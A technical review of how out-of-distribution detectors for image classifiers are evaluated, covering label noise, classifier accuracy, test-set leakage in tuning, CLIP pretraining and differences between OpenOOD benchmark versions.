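The effect of augmentation on ASH varied with the dataset in tests by Zhang and colleagues, who advise that augmentation helps detection. In their near-outlier test for ImageNet, AugMix, which combines several altered copies of a picture, raised ASH's score from 78.17 to 82.16, the best result of any method, and the other five augmentations raised it a little. On their 200-class version of ImageNet, five of the same six augmentations lowered ASH's score.

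### Wrong labels in the training data

The classifiers in these tests were trained on carefully checked labels, which many real projects do not have. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) tested 20 post-hoc detectors on classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. Some of the errors were real, made by paid annotators of CIFAR images or by the automatic collection of clothing pictures from shopping websites. Others were synthetic, with the same overall error rate as the real ones.

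The study used 22 sets of training labels, four of them clean, and three architectures: a ResNet-18, a small transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolutions nor attention. Training each combination with three seeds and saving an early and a late version of each run gave 22 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 396 classifiers. The test labels were always correct.

With only 9% of CIFAR-10's training labels wrong, the median AUROC over all detectors and classifiers fell by more than five points. These figures give the median AUROC, in percent, over seven outlier datasets for five of the detectors, with real labelling errors in the training data.

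| Detector | Clean labels | 9% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrix | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1 | 87.9 | 86.7 |
| KNN | 93.6 | 90.1 | 86.3 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 91.3 | 85.2 | 82.5 |
| Energy | 91.3 | 84.9 | 83.0 |

The table gives only each detector's best result across 18 classifiers, so it leaves out serious failures. The Gram-matrix detector, for example, leads at 40%, but it did well only on the ResNet-18 and often scored below 50% on the other two architectures.

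Detection depends on the kind of label error as well as the amount. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that classifiers trained with the same share of wrong labels had comparable accuracy whether the errors were real or synthetic, but detection suffered most when the errors fell on images completely at random. With 17% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, the energy score's best AUROC was 89.9% for real errors and 77.9% for random ones. They suggest that people make more mistakes on certain classes and on ambiguous pictures, so the network can stay confident about the rest, while random errors make it less confident about everything, which narrows the gap between inliers and outliers.

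Almost all detectors performed better with the early version of the network, chosen for its accuracy on clean validation images, than with the late one. A network trained for long enough starts to memorise the wrong labels.

### Does a more accurate classifier detect outliers better?

Henriksson and colleagues concluded that detection improves with the quality of the classifier, but Krumpl and colleagues found that this holds only up to a point. Averaged over their 21 detectors, AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and declined slightly above that. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.38 below 76.2% accuracy and −0.08 above it.

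The evidence for the decline is weaker than for the rise. A correlation of −0.08 means that accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. Krumpl and colleagues report it as highly significant, which is possible only if the test counts every detector's results on the same networks as separate observations. With at most 56 independent networks, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size. It is safer to conclude that, above 76%, accuracy hardly predicts how well the average detector performs. The decline is clear for some detectors, especially SCALE and ReAct.

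The networks below 76% accuracy are mostly those trained on adversarial examples. This training lowers accuracy but also brings the logits closer together, so accuracy may not explain the rise.

For some detectors, part of the correlation follows from arithmetic. Suppose the classifier gets a share a of the inliers right. The ordinary AUROC is then a weighted average of two others, one for correctly classified inliers against outliers and one for misclassified inliers against outliers:

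AUROC = a × AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) × AUROC(incorrect).

In the tests by Krumpl and colleagues, the two values were 90.7 and 67.7 for maximum softmax probability, 89.1 and 84.0 for KNN, and 89.7 and 89.7 for the Gram-matrix detector. If accuracy rose from 76% to 86% and these values stayed the same, maximum softmax probability would gain 2.3 points, KNN 0.5 and the Gram-matrix detector nothing. The gain for maximum softmax probability would come entirely from having fewer misclassified inliers in the test.

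Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was strongest for maximum softmax probability and generally weaker for detectors that use earlier parts of the network. When maximum softmax probability was used to separate misclassified inliers from outliers, its median AUROC was about 0.5, and more accurate classifiers improved it little or not at all. They therefore object to the claim that outlier detection needs only a better classifier.

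Arithmetic is only part of the explanation, however. Krumpl and colleagues found that as accuracy increases, both separate AUROCs rise and then fall, including the one for misclassified inliers. Their low-accuracy networks were trained on adversarial examples, whereas many of the low-accuracy networks of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues were trained with wrong labels. The two kinds of training may damage the features differently.

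Much of the disagreement about accuracy arises because the studies included different classifiers. Henriksson and colleagues included networks from the early epochs, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues included networks trained with up to 40% wrong labels. A network that has learned little has poor features, so detection and accuracy tend to rise together over such a wide range. Szyc and colleagues mostly compared networks whose accuracies differed by about a point, where seeds and other details outweigh any effect of accuracy. When their augmentations changed accuracy by more than ten points, they too saw a correlation, though with many exceptions.

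The correlation between accuracy and outlier detection also depends on which detectors and architectures are compared. Krumpl and colleagues note that earlier studies by Vaze and by Galil, which found a positive correlation, compared many architectures but few detectors, mainly maximum softmax probability. A study by Wang found a negative correlation on large datasets, but for networks trained with outlier exposure. Zhang and colleagues expected more accurate architectures to detect outliers better. Their two vision transformers classified about 81% of ImageNet's test images correctly, five percentage points more than the ResNet-50, but were not clearly better at detecting outliers. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis did much better.

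Krumpl and colleagues recommend the leading benchmark methods for conventionally trained networks, and detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN and the Gram matrix, for networks with more elaborate training. The second recommendation depends on which outliers are used in the test. The Gram-matrix detector had the second-best average rank over their 56 networks, but half of their outlier groups were extreme or synthetic images. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on a conventional ResNet-50 without those groups, its AUROC on near outliers was 61.7%, more than 14 points below that of maximum softmax probability.

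## Which outliers may a detector see before the test?

Maximum softmax probability needs only a classifier trained on inliers. Many other detectors use outliers to choose a setting, fit weights or train the network. If those outliers resemble the ones in the test, a detector can score well by recognising them and still miss every other kind.

### Levels of access

| What the detector uses before the test | Example |
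|---|---|
| Inliers only | Maximum softmax probability |
| Validation outliers, to choose one or two settings | ODIN with a tuned temperature and pixel shift |
| Outliers, to fit a set of weights | The original Mahalanobis detector, which weights the network's layers by logistic regression |
| Outliers, to train the network | Outlier exposure |
| A model pretrained on a very large collection of images | Detectors based on CLIP |

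Suppose the test outliers are house numbers from SVHN. A detector trained on 1,000 other house numbers only has to recognise similar images, while a detector trained only on inliers has to detect a kind of image it has never seen. If a ranking includes both, the first detector's score partly reflects this extra information. The comparison is therefore informative only if the 
second detector wins, because access to outliers can't explain that result.

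The same method can be at different levels in different papers. ODIN, for example, used outliers from the test dataset in its original paper, separate validation outliers in OpenOOD v1.5, and no outliers in the tests by Tajwar and colleagues.

### Settings chosen on the test source

Zhang and colleagues list ODIN and the original Mahalanobis detector among the methods whose developers chose settings using test samples. ODIN's tuning images came from the same dataset as its test images but did not overlap with them. Lee and Kang (2026) point out in *Dataset identity, not novelty* that the Mahalanobis detector has a different set of layer weights for each outlier dataset.

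A deployed system uses one temperature and one set of weights for every input. It can't switch to the settings for house numbers when a house number arrives, because it would first have to recognise the house number as an outlier.

For each detector, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) chose the single set of parameters with the best average AUROC over their outlier sets. Using one setting for all the sets is closer to real use, but they still used the test outliers to choose it.

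Some recent work still tunes detectors on the same source of outliers used for the test. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tests, among other things, how well detectors detect ink marks on pictures of skin. For each kind of artefact, it reports the setting with the best average performance on that same artefact over 25 seeds. The choice of setting can affect the conclusion. With the Mahalanobis detector on a ResNet-18, red ink was easier to detect than purple or black ink at most layers, but this advantage disappeared at some layers.

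The paper argues that a fair comparison needs a broad search over settings. Such a search prevents a method from losing because of one bad setting. But if the search uses the test outliers, the best result is higher than a user could expect, and methods with more settings have more chances to benefit.

Test labels can leak through the choice of training checkpoint as well as through the choice of settings. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) measures this effect in detectors of anomalous graphs, such as unusual molecules. Choosing the checkpoint with the test labels raised AUROC by an average of 4.13 points over 12 detectors. Using settings specific to each dataset added 1.53 points, for a total of 5.66. A paper that explains only how it chose its settings could therefore leave out the larger leak. Data leakage also affects machine learning well beyond outlier detection. Balachandran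 cites a 2023 survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that documents it in 17 scientific fields.

### Testing on a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets instead of two. It works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on the inliers, for example CIFAR-10.
2. Choose the detector's threshold and other settings so that they separate held-out inliers from one outlier dataset, for example handwritten digits.
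3. Measure accuracy on new inliers and an equal number of outliers from another dataset, for example pictures of clothes.

The study used seven image datasets and two kinds of noise, and tested every compatible combination. This gave 308 experiments for each of 34 detector variants, or 10,472 in total. For comparison, it also included the usual test, in which the outliers for tuning and testing come from the same dataset, on all 46 possible pairs.

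One of the detectors was an ordinary binary classifier trained to tell the inliers from one outlier dataset. It was almost perfect in the usual test, but on a third dataset its average accuracy fell to 68% with both a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50. Guessing would give 50%. The usual test generally overestimated methods most when they had a lot of freedom to fit the outliers. ODIN, which has only a temperature, a pixel shift and a threshold to choose, did best on the more complex images, although its average accuracy there was still below 80%.

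These drops are harder to interpret because accuracy also depends on the threshold. Suppose all inliers score below 0.3, the validation outliers score about 0.9 and the test outliers about 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 separates the inliers from the validation outliers perfectly but accepts every test outlier, so the accuracy on a balanced test is 50%. The AUROC is 1, because every test outlier scores higher than every inlier. A fall in accuracy can therefore come from a threshold that doesn't suit the new outliers, from a worse ranking, or from both. Either problem matters in deployment, but only a worse ranking lowers the AUROC that most papers report.

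### Training the network on outliers

Outlier exposure and similar methods need thousands of outliers for training, and these can easily include classes that also appear in the test. This happened in the first version of OpenOOD. Zhang and colleagues write that the overlap "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem", since the network could learn to reject the same classes used in the test.

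OpenOOD version 1.5 has a new set of training outliers for CIFAR. It contains 597 ImageNet classes, which are the 800 that are not in Tiny ImageNet, one of the test sets, minus 203 that are related to CIFAR's classes. For the benchmark's 200-class version of ImageNet, the training outliers are the other 800 classes. The benchmark provides no training outliers for the full ImageNet, because it is hard to find images that don't overlap with the test sets.

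The table shows the results of outlier exposure with the corrected data. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over three runs of a ResNet-18. The baseline is maximum softmax probability on a network trained without outliers.

| Inliers | Near, baseline | Near, outlier exposure | Far, baseline | Far, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 94.82 | 90.73 | 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 88.30 | 77.76 | 81.41 |
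| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.34 | 84.84 | 90.13 | 89.02 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on outliers helps mainly when they resemble the test outliers. On CIFAR-100, the gain is eight points on near outliers, which include Tiny ImageNet, and less than four on far outliers. Tiny ImageNet shares no classes with the training outliers, but both consist of ImageNet pictures. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation less well, because the gain on far outliers is more than five points even though they include digits and textures.

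In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) tested networks on outliers from familiar and unfamiliar sources. They used CIFAR-10 as inliers and OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs, as training outliers. The figures are the percentages of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of inliers, so lower is better.

| Detector | OpenImages | SVHN | Celebrity faces | CIFAR-100 |
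|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained without outliers | 63.71 | 47.87 | 76.00 | 60.43 |
| Separate binary classifier | 0.00 | 6.21 | 8.68 | 83.79 |
| Outlier exposure | 3.46 | 9.58 | 0.45 | 54.05 |

The binary classifier made no errors on new OpenImages pictures, so a test on OpenImages alone would have made it look perfect. But on CIFAR-100 it did much worse than a classifier that had never seen an outlier.

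Outlier exposure is less vulnerable because its score also depends on the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved what an ideally trained network would output. If q(x) is the probability that x is an inlier rather than a training outlier, and there are K classes, the probability it gives to class y is

p(y | x) = q(x) × p(y | x, inlier) + (1 − q(x)) / K.

Suppose a network with ten classes wrongly assigns an outlier from an unfamiliar source a probability q(x) = 0.9 of being an inlier. If the picture fits none of the classes well, the largest class probability might be 0.4, and the confidence is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 / 10 = 0.37. An inlier with the same q(x) and a class probability of 0.99 gets 0.90. The classifier's uncertainty can thus still reveal an outlier that the comparison with the training outliers missed.

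A mean over outlier datasets can hide the binary classifier's weakness. With CIFAR-100 as inliers, the classifier accepted 96.50% of CIFAR-10 images, while outlier exposure accepted 84.64%. But the classifier's mean over the unfamiliar datasets was slightly better (32.50 against 35.03), mostly because it accepted far fewer images of house numbers.

### Holding out the whole dataset

The October 2026 preprint by Lee and Kang measures how much of a detector's reported gain depends on having seen the test source. They split the inliers into halves A and B, and each outlier dataset t into halves tₐ and t_b. They then fit the same detector in two ways and test it on the same images, B and t_b:

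- In the within protocol, the detector is fitted to A and tₐ, so it has seen other images from the test dataset. Its AUROC is w(t).
- In the hold-out protocol, the detector is fitted to A and the fitting halves of all the other outlier datasets, but to nothing from t. Its AUROC is h(t).

The inflation is the average difference over the set T of outlier datasets:

I = (1/|T|) Σₜ (w(t) − h(t)).

The experiments used five outlier datasets and 11 published networks for ImageNet. For CIFAR-100, they used six outlier datasets and six architectures, each trained with three seeds. The starting point is a score with no settings, which combines the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all classes. The other rows allow progressively more fitting. "Whitened features" are rescaled to vary equally in every direction within a class.

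| What the detector fits | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, chosen on a designated validation set | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| One constant, chosen on the test dataset | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| A linear combination of 13 scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
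| A linear function of the whitened features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

On ImageNet, the linear function of the features seems to improve AUROC by 9.78 points over the score without settings, but the gain is only 2.52 points when the outlier dataset is entirely new to the detector. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.67 points becomes a loss of 6.14 points.

The change is even larger at a fixed threshold. With a threshold that accepts 95% of inliers, the same linear function wrongly accepts 4.98% of ImageNet's outliers in the within protocol and 35.32% in the hold-out protocol. On CIFAR-100, the share rises from 26.20% to 79.84%, which is worse than the 72.72% for the score without settings.

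### Why holding out images is not enough

The within protocol already follows the usual advice to test on images not used for fitting. This can reveal whether a detector has memorised individual images, but not whether it has learned to recognise the dataset, because the held-out images come from that dataset too.

For example, suppose the inliers are scattered in two dimensions around (0, 0), house numbers around (3, 0) and textures around (0, 3), all with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A linear detector trained to separate the inliers from half of the house numbers will use only the horizontal coordinate. Its AUROC is 0.98 on the other half but 0.5 on textures, which differ from the inliers only vertically. Testing it on more house numbers, however many, would not reveal this failure.

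Lee and Kang derive a formula for this effect. Let Δₜ be the displacement of dataset t's mean from the inliers' mean, and let θₜ be the angle between Δₜ and the average displacement of the other outlier datasets. If separation means the distance between the mean scores of inliers and outliers, in standard deviations, then

separation (within) − separation (held out) = ‖Δₜ‖ × (1 − cos θₜ).

In the example, the length is 3 and the angle is 90°, so the hold-out protocol loses all three units of separation. If the angle were 60°, it would lose 1.5 units and the AUROC would be 0.86. The formula assumes that the detector is linear and that inliers and outliers have the same spread. Over 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflation.

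The inflation grows slowly with the number of fitted parameters. When Lee and Kang replaced the linear combination of 13 scores with larger and larger networks, the number of parameters rose from 13 to about 540,000, but the inflation on ImageNet rose only from 1.94 to 3.55 points.

It matters more whether the detector can tell which classes an input is close to. One linear detector received the distances to all classes in a fixed class order, and another received the same distances sorted by size. On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.33 points with the fixed order and 3.11 with sorted distances. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.83 and 6.83. The inflation was larger with the fixed order on all 17 networks. The fixed order lets the detector use rules such as "outliers lie near the honeycomb class", which sorting makes impossible. Such a rule might work for a collection of textures but not for photographs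 of plants.

A large inflation means that the usual test is misleading, but the detector may still be good. On ImageNet, the detector with the fixed order still had the higher AUROC on new datasets (90.11 against 88.94). The linear function of the features also had the best held-out result in the table above. Lee and Kang write that every fit beyond a single constant fails. This is a fair criticism of the reported gains, but it is too strong for the ImageNet detectors, some of which did improve.

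### How safe is a single constant?

Choosing one constant on a designated validation set gave an average inflation of −0.02 points on ImageNet and +0.01 on CIFAR-100. Lee and Kang think this supports the common practice of tuning one setting on such a set. The result is reassuring, with two reservations.

The constant had little effect. The tuned score was 0.27 points better than the score without settings on ImageNet and 0.10 points worse on CIFAR-100, so there was hardly any gain to inflate. A setting that changes the ranking more might give a different result. Lee and Kang acknowledge that the designated sets, OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100, are also test sets. One of the five ImageNet results and one of the six CIFAR-100 results therefore still come from a source used for tuning.

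Choosing the constant separately on each test dataset, as Liang and colleagues did with ODIN's settings, inflated scores by 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100. Many papers claim improvements no larger than these.

A constant may not work well for another classifier either. For two ResNet-50 networks with different training recipes, the best values were 0.0761 and 0.0073. Reusing a published value on a different network could make the detector look worse than it is.

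One way to avoid the problem is to choose a detector's settings without using real outliers. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) simulates outliers from the inlier data and compares this with simpler substitutes, such as random noise and slightly altered inliers. Lee and Kang tried the paper's approach on CIFAR-100 by retraining the classifier on subsets of its classes. The resulting detector did worse than their own score, which has no settings to choose, and the chosen constant varied tenfold depending on which classes they left out. They tested only one constant on one inlier dataset, so the approach may still work for other detectors.

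Lee and Kang also make a fair comparison across levels of access. They tuned KNN and three other detectors on the test sets, which gives these detectors an advantage. The score with no settings to tune still had the higher average AUROC, 89.08 on ImageNet compared with 86.01 for the best of the four.

### What has a pretrained model already seen?

CLIP learned to match images with text from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. A detector built on CLIP may therefore rely on a model pretrained on many outliers, even if the detector itself was tuned and trained without any. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines zero-shot detection as working without training samples or labels from the target domain. A detector can meet this definition even if the pretraining data included pictures of every class in the test.

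"Unseen" can therefore mean at least three things:

- The test images themselves were not in the pretraining data.
- The pretraining data contained no pictures of the outlier classes.
- The names of the outlier classes are not among those the detector compares the image with.

For a classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, all three conditions hold. With CLIP, the person running the test usually controls only the last one. A fur seal is an outlier for ImageNet because no ImageNet class describes it, but CLIP may well have learned from captioned pictures of fur seals. The detector may also have seen the outlier's name, since NegLabel's list of unrelated words could include "fur seal".

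*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, sorts methods by whether they use outlier images and whether they have access to outlier texts. This usefully extends the levels above, since two CLIP detectors can differ in both respects. But the survey classifies what a method adds to the pretrained model, so two methods in the same group may use models with very different pretraining data.

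The evidence on the effect of pretraining is indirect. Zhang and colleagues compared three vision transformers of the same size, with ImageNet as inliers. One was trained on ImageNet with labels, and the other two were CLIP and DINOv2. DINOv2 was trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. CLIP was much better than the ImageNet network on far outliers, but the results on near outliers were mixed. DINOv2, with a linear classifier trained on its features, beat the ImageNet network on both near and far outliers. Pretraining data that included the outlier classes could explain part of this, but the networks also differ in the number of training images and the training method.

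Pretraining can also fail to cover the inliers. According to *COOkeD* (2025), the performance of zero-shot CLIP depends on how well the test images match the image-text pairs it was trained on. When the inliers were textures, which its training data covers poorly, CLIP detected near outliers very poorly, and a much smaller ResNet-18 trained on texture images did far better. A ranking made on everyday photographs, which CLIP's training data covers well, may therefore not hold for specialised images.

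To measure the effect of exposure directly, researchers would have to search a model's pretraining data for the outlier classes, then compare how well the detector identifies common ones with how well it identifies rare or absent ones that are similarly close to the inliers. Without this check, a CLIP detector's lead over a classifier trained from scratch can't be attributed to its scoring rule. Comparing scoring rules on the same pretrained model removes most of this uncertainty, as long as the rules use the same class names and papers report any additional word lists.

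## What do the shared benchmarks fix, and what do they leave open?

Changing the datasets, metrics, classifier or tuning can change which detector performs best, so results from two papers are comparable only if all four match. A shared benchmark fixes these choices for everyone who uses it. Henriksson and colleagues proposed one for safety engineers in 2019. In 2022, Yang and colleagues published OpenOOD, now a common reference for image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues later revised it as version 1.5.

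### A framework from safety engineering

Safety certification requires a car maker to explain why its software is safe, in a structured argument known as a safety case. The automotive standard ISO 26262 relies partly on methods such as code review, which reveal little about a network with hundreds of millions of weights. A detector that watches the network in operation could support the safety case, but only if developers can show how well the detector works. Henriksson and colleagues found no established way to do this, so they proposed testing every detector on the same six cases, built from four combinations of datasets:

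| Inliers | Outliers | Training images | Test inliers | Test outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Characters from other alphabets (Omniglot) | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Simulated highway in sunshine | The same highway in fog | 7,629 | 788 | 787 |
| Simulated highway in sunshine | City streets | 7,629 | 788 | 488 |
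| Real daytime driving without rain | Driving at night | 120,000 | 127,500 | 75,000 |
| Real daytime driving without rain | Driving in rain | 120,000 | 127,500 | 60,000 |

Fog, night and rain change the conditions but not the kinds of object on the road, so the outliers in three of the six cases would be inliers under the labelling rule of OpenOOD v1.5.

The two real driving cases provide less evidence than their number of images suggests, because all the images come from 74 five-minute videos in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Henriksson and colleagues do not say whether frames from the same video can appear in both the training and the test set. They also give the size of the simulated training set as 7,629 images in the list of cases but 8,413 in the description of the experiment.

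The framework requires four plots for each case: the ROC curve, the precision-recall curve, the histogram of outlier scores and the risk-coverage curve. The seven metrics are AUROC, AUPR, TPR05, P95, FNR95, CBPL and CBFAD. All detectors in a case must use the same classifier, and if one detector has access to the classifier's inner layers, the others must too. Detectors may use the network and its training data, but they must not be designed using the outlier set.

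The classifier rule makes comparisons fair within one paper but not between papers, because it does not specify which classifier to use. One team could test its detectors on a VGG16 and another on a DenseNet, and both would be following the framework. Henriksson and colleagues also say they do not cover how training details, such as overfitting or dropout, affect detection. The later studies of seeds and training recipes found that these details can reverse a ranking.

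The paper demonstrates the framework but does not compare detectors on the same case. It tests maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 and an autoencoder on the simulated highway, and it does not use the digits or the real driving videos. Other researchers need the simulated images to run two of the six cases, and in 2019 Henriksson and colleagues planned to publish them. Their larger 2022 study kept only one of the six cases, CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet.

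### What OpenOOD was meant to repair

Yang and colleagues had three complaints about the image literature. Some papers reported results only on datasets where their method did well. Some tests were so easy that scores exceeded 99%, which made a further gain of 0.2 points meaningless. Papers that used the same datasets could still prepare the images differently.

Zhang and colleagues describe three "pitfalls". The first is confusing terminology, which keeps research on open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection apart. The second is inconsistent datasets. They charted the inlier and outlier datasets used in more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no common pattern, even after the first version of OpenOOD came out. The third is leakage, which happens when researchers use the test outliers to train a method or choose its settings.

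The first version had nine benchmarks: one for defects in industrial products, four that split the classes of a single dataset, and four that pair whole datasets. Yang and colleagues ran 35 methods on them, using one architecture for each inlier dataset, and tried at most five values for any setting. They say the main weakness is that they ran each method only once.

Version 1.5 focuses on image classification and has four standard tests and two full-spectrum tests. The full-spectrum tests also count images of known classes under covariate shift as inliers.

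| Inliers | Near outliers | Far outliers | Validation outliers | Classifier | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 3 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Held-out part of OpenImage-O | ResNet-18 | 3 |
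| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Held-out part of OpenImage-O | ResNet-50 and two transformers | 1 |

The benchmark also sets aside 1,000 of the 10,000 test images in each CIFAR dataset and 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images in the full ImageNet as inliers for tuning. For a post-hoc detector, the software tries a range of settings, keeps the one with the best AUROC on the validation images, and then runs the test. A user can evaluate a trained ImageNet network with a few lines of code and submit the result to an online leaderboard.

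These are some of the results, given as AUROC in percent. LogitNorm is a training method that normalises the logits.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| KNN | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| LogitNorm | 92.33 | 96.74 | 74.62 | 91.54 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
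| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

ASH is the best of these methods on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every benchmark, and that training methods do best on small datasets and post-hoc detectors on ImageNet. The two datasets also use different networks, but network depth does not fully explain the change in ASH's ranking. On the 200-class version of ImageNet, which uses a ResNet-18 like the CIFAR tests, ASH was within a point of maximum softmax probability on near outliers and almost four points ahead on far ones.

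The benchmark also measures how long each detector takes, which papers rarely report. On a batch of 200 ImageNet images, some detectors added almost nothing to the classifier's running time, while KNN, ASH and several others could take orders of magnitude longer. A system with a tight time limit might therefore be unable to use the top-ranked detector.

### Two versions with different rankings

Comparing the two versions of OpenOOD informally tests how much a benchmark fixes. Both use a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives AUROC in percent on the outliers classed as near in each version.

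| Method | CIFAR-10, v1 | CIFAR-10, v1.5 | ImageNet-1K, v1 | ImageNet-1K, v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.9 | 88.03 | 69.3 | 76.02 |
| ODIN | 77.5 | 82.87 | 73.2 | 74.75 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 87.58 | 73.5 | 75.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.5 | 84.20 | 68.3 | 55.44 |
| KNN | 90.5 | 90.64 | 80.8 | 71.10 |
| Outlier exposure | 76.4 | 94.82 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, both versions take their near outliers from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Energy and KNN score about the same in both, but Mahalanobis gains almost 18 points in version 1.5. An unlucky training run probably doesn't explain the gain, because it is more than seven times the standard deviation between Mahalanobis's training runs in version 1.5. Version 1.5 also corrected errors in the code and changed the validation data, and either could be responsible.

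At least part of outlier exposure's gain of more than 18 points comes from a change in its training data. Yang and colleagues trained it on all of Tiny ImageNet, which includes cats and dogs, so the network learned to be uncertain about some of CIFAR-10's own classes. On CIFAR-100, the same procedure reduced the classifier's accuracy to 51.4%, compared with 76.8% in version 1.5. They concluded that extra outlier data "seems not necessary" or needs further study. With the corrected data, outlier exposure has the best near-outlier score of any method on both CIFAR datasets.

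On ImageNet, KNN beats maximum softmax probability by 11.5 points in OpenOOD version 1 and loses by 4.9 in version 1.5. The two versions use completely different near outliers for ImageNet. Version 1 used Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. ImageNet-O contains pictures selected because a ResNet-50 assigned them an ImageNet class with high confidence. Testing maximum softmax probability on a ResNet-50 with these pictures almost guarantees a poor result, so Zhang and colleagues avoid the dataset. A paper that reports "near-outlier AUROC on OpenOOD" therefore has to name the version.

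### What makes an ImageNet outlier "near"?

iNaturalist and OpenImage-O moved from the near group to the far group between versions, although the pictures did not change. Yang and colleagues had defined near outliers as those that differ from the inliers only in content, and far outliers as those that also differ clearly in appearance. Zhang and colleagues kept a grouping by content and appearance for CIFAR. They found it hard to apply to ImageNet, whose 1,000 varied classes resemble almost anything, so they grouped its outlier datasets by how well detectors performed on them.

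On ImageNet, OpenOOD's "near" outliers are those that were difficult for the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tried, so the finding that near outliers are harder than far ones follows from the definition. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, describes OpenOOD's near outliers as semantically similar to the inliers, which fits the CIFAR tests but not how the ImageNet outliers were grouped.

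Mislabelled pictures can also make a dataset difficult. If the contaminated pictures that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in SSB-hard score like inliers, even a perfect detector would average only 89.6% on the near group. The benchmark's best result, 82.16%, is much closer to this maximum than to 100%.

The same contamination may have affected another conclusion. Zhang and colleagues observed slower progress on ImageNet's near outliers than on its far ones, and suggest that researchers designed their methods mainly for far outliers. But if 41.6% of SSB-hard images score like inliers, a true ten-point improvement is measured as 5.8 points, and averaging that with a ten-point improvement on NINCO gives 7.9. Progress on near outliers would therefore look slower even if methods had improved equally on both groups. Textures, in the far group, also has some contamination, but less than SSB-hard.

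OpenOOD v1.5 uses the same groups for every detector, so comparisons between detectors remain fair, and only the two group names are harder to interpret. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead group by distance in CLIP's features, which depends on CLIP but not on the tested detectors' scores.

### When the time of an alarm matters

Zhang and colleagues tested three of their detectors on a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph of the face, using textures and scenes as outliers. They take the result as evidence that their framework applies to other tasks, because on each outlier set some detector had an AUROC about ten points or more above guessing. However, no detector was better than guessing on both sets, so although the software ran on the new task, the results gave no reason to trust any of the three detectors there. Energy had an AUROC of 63.65% on scenes and 45.30%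 on textures, while maximum logit had 41.47% on scenes and 59.61% on textures.

Other tasks also require different measures. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and its learned rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Unlike an image classifier's answer, which has no effect on the next test picture, an agent's action affects everything it observes afterwards. If an engine sticks on a vehicle the agent controls, the agent may end up in situations it would never otherwise reach.

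*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this setting. Its demonstration uses LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. At each step, the agent receives eight numbers, such as the spacecraft's position and tilt, and picks one of four actions. Mittag et al. fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested them on 20 flights with each of nine faults. A flight lasts up to 500 steps, and the fault starts at step 166.

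Four of the faults, including a stuck engine, act during the flight. The other five change only the recording of a normal flight, for example by adding sensor noise or delaying the readings. This makes them easier to produce but less realistic, because an agent that received delayed readings would fly differently.

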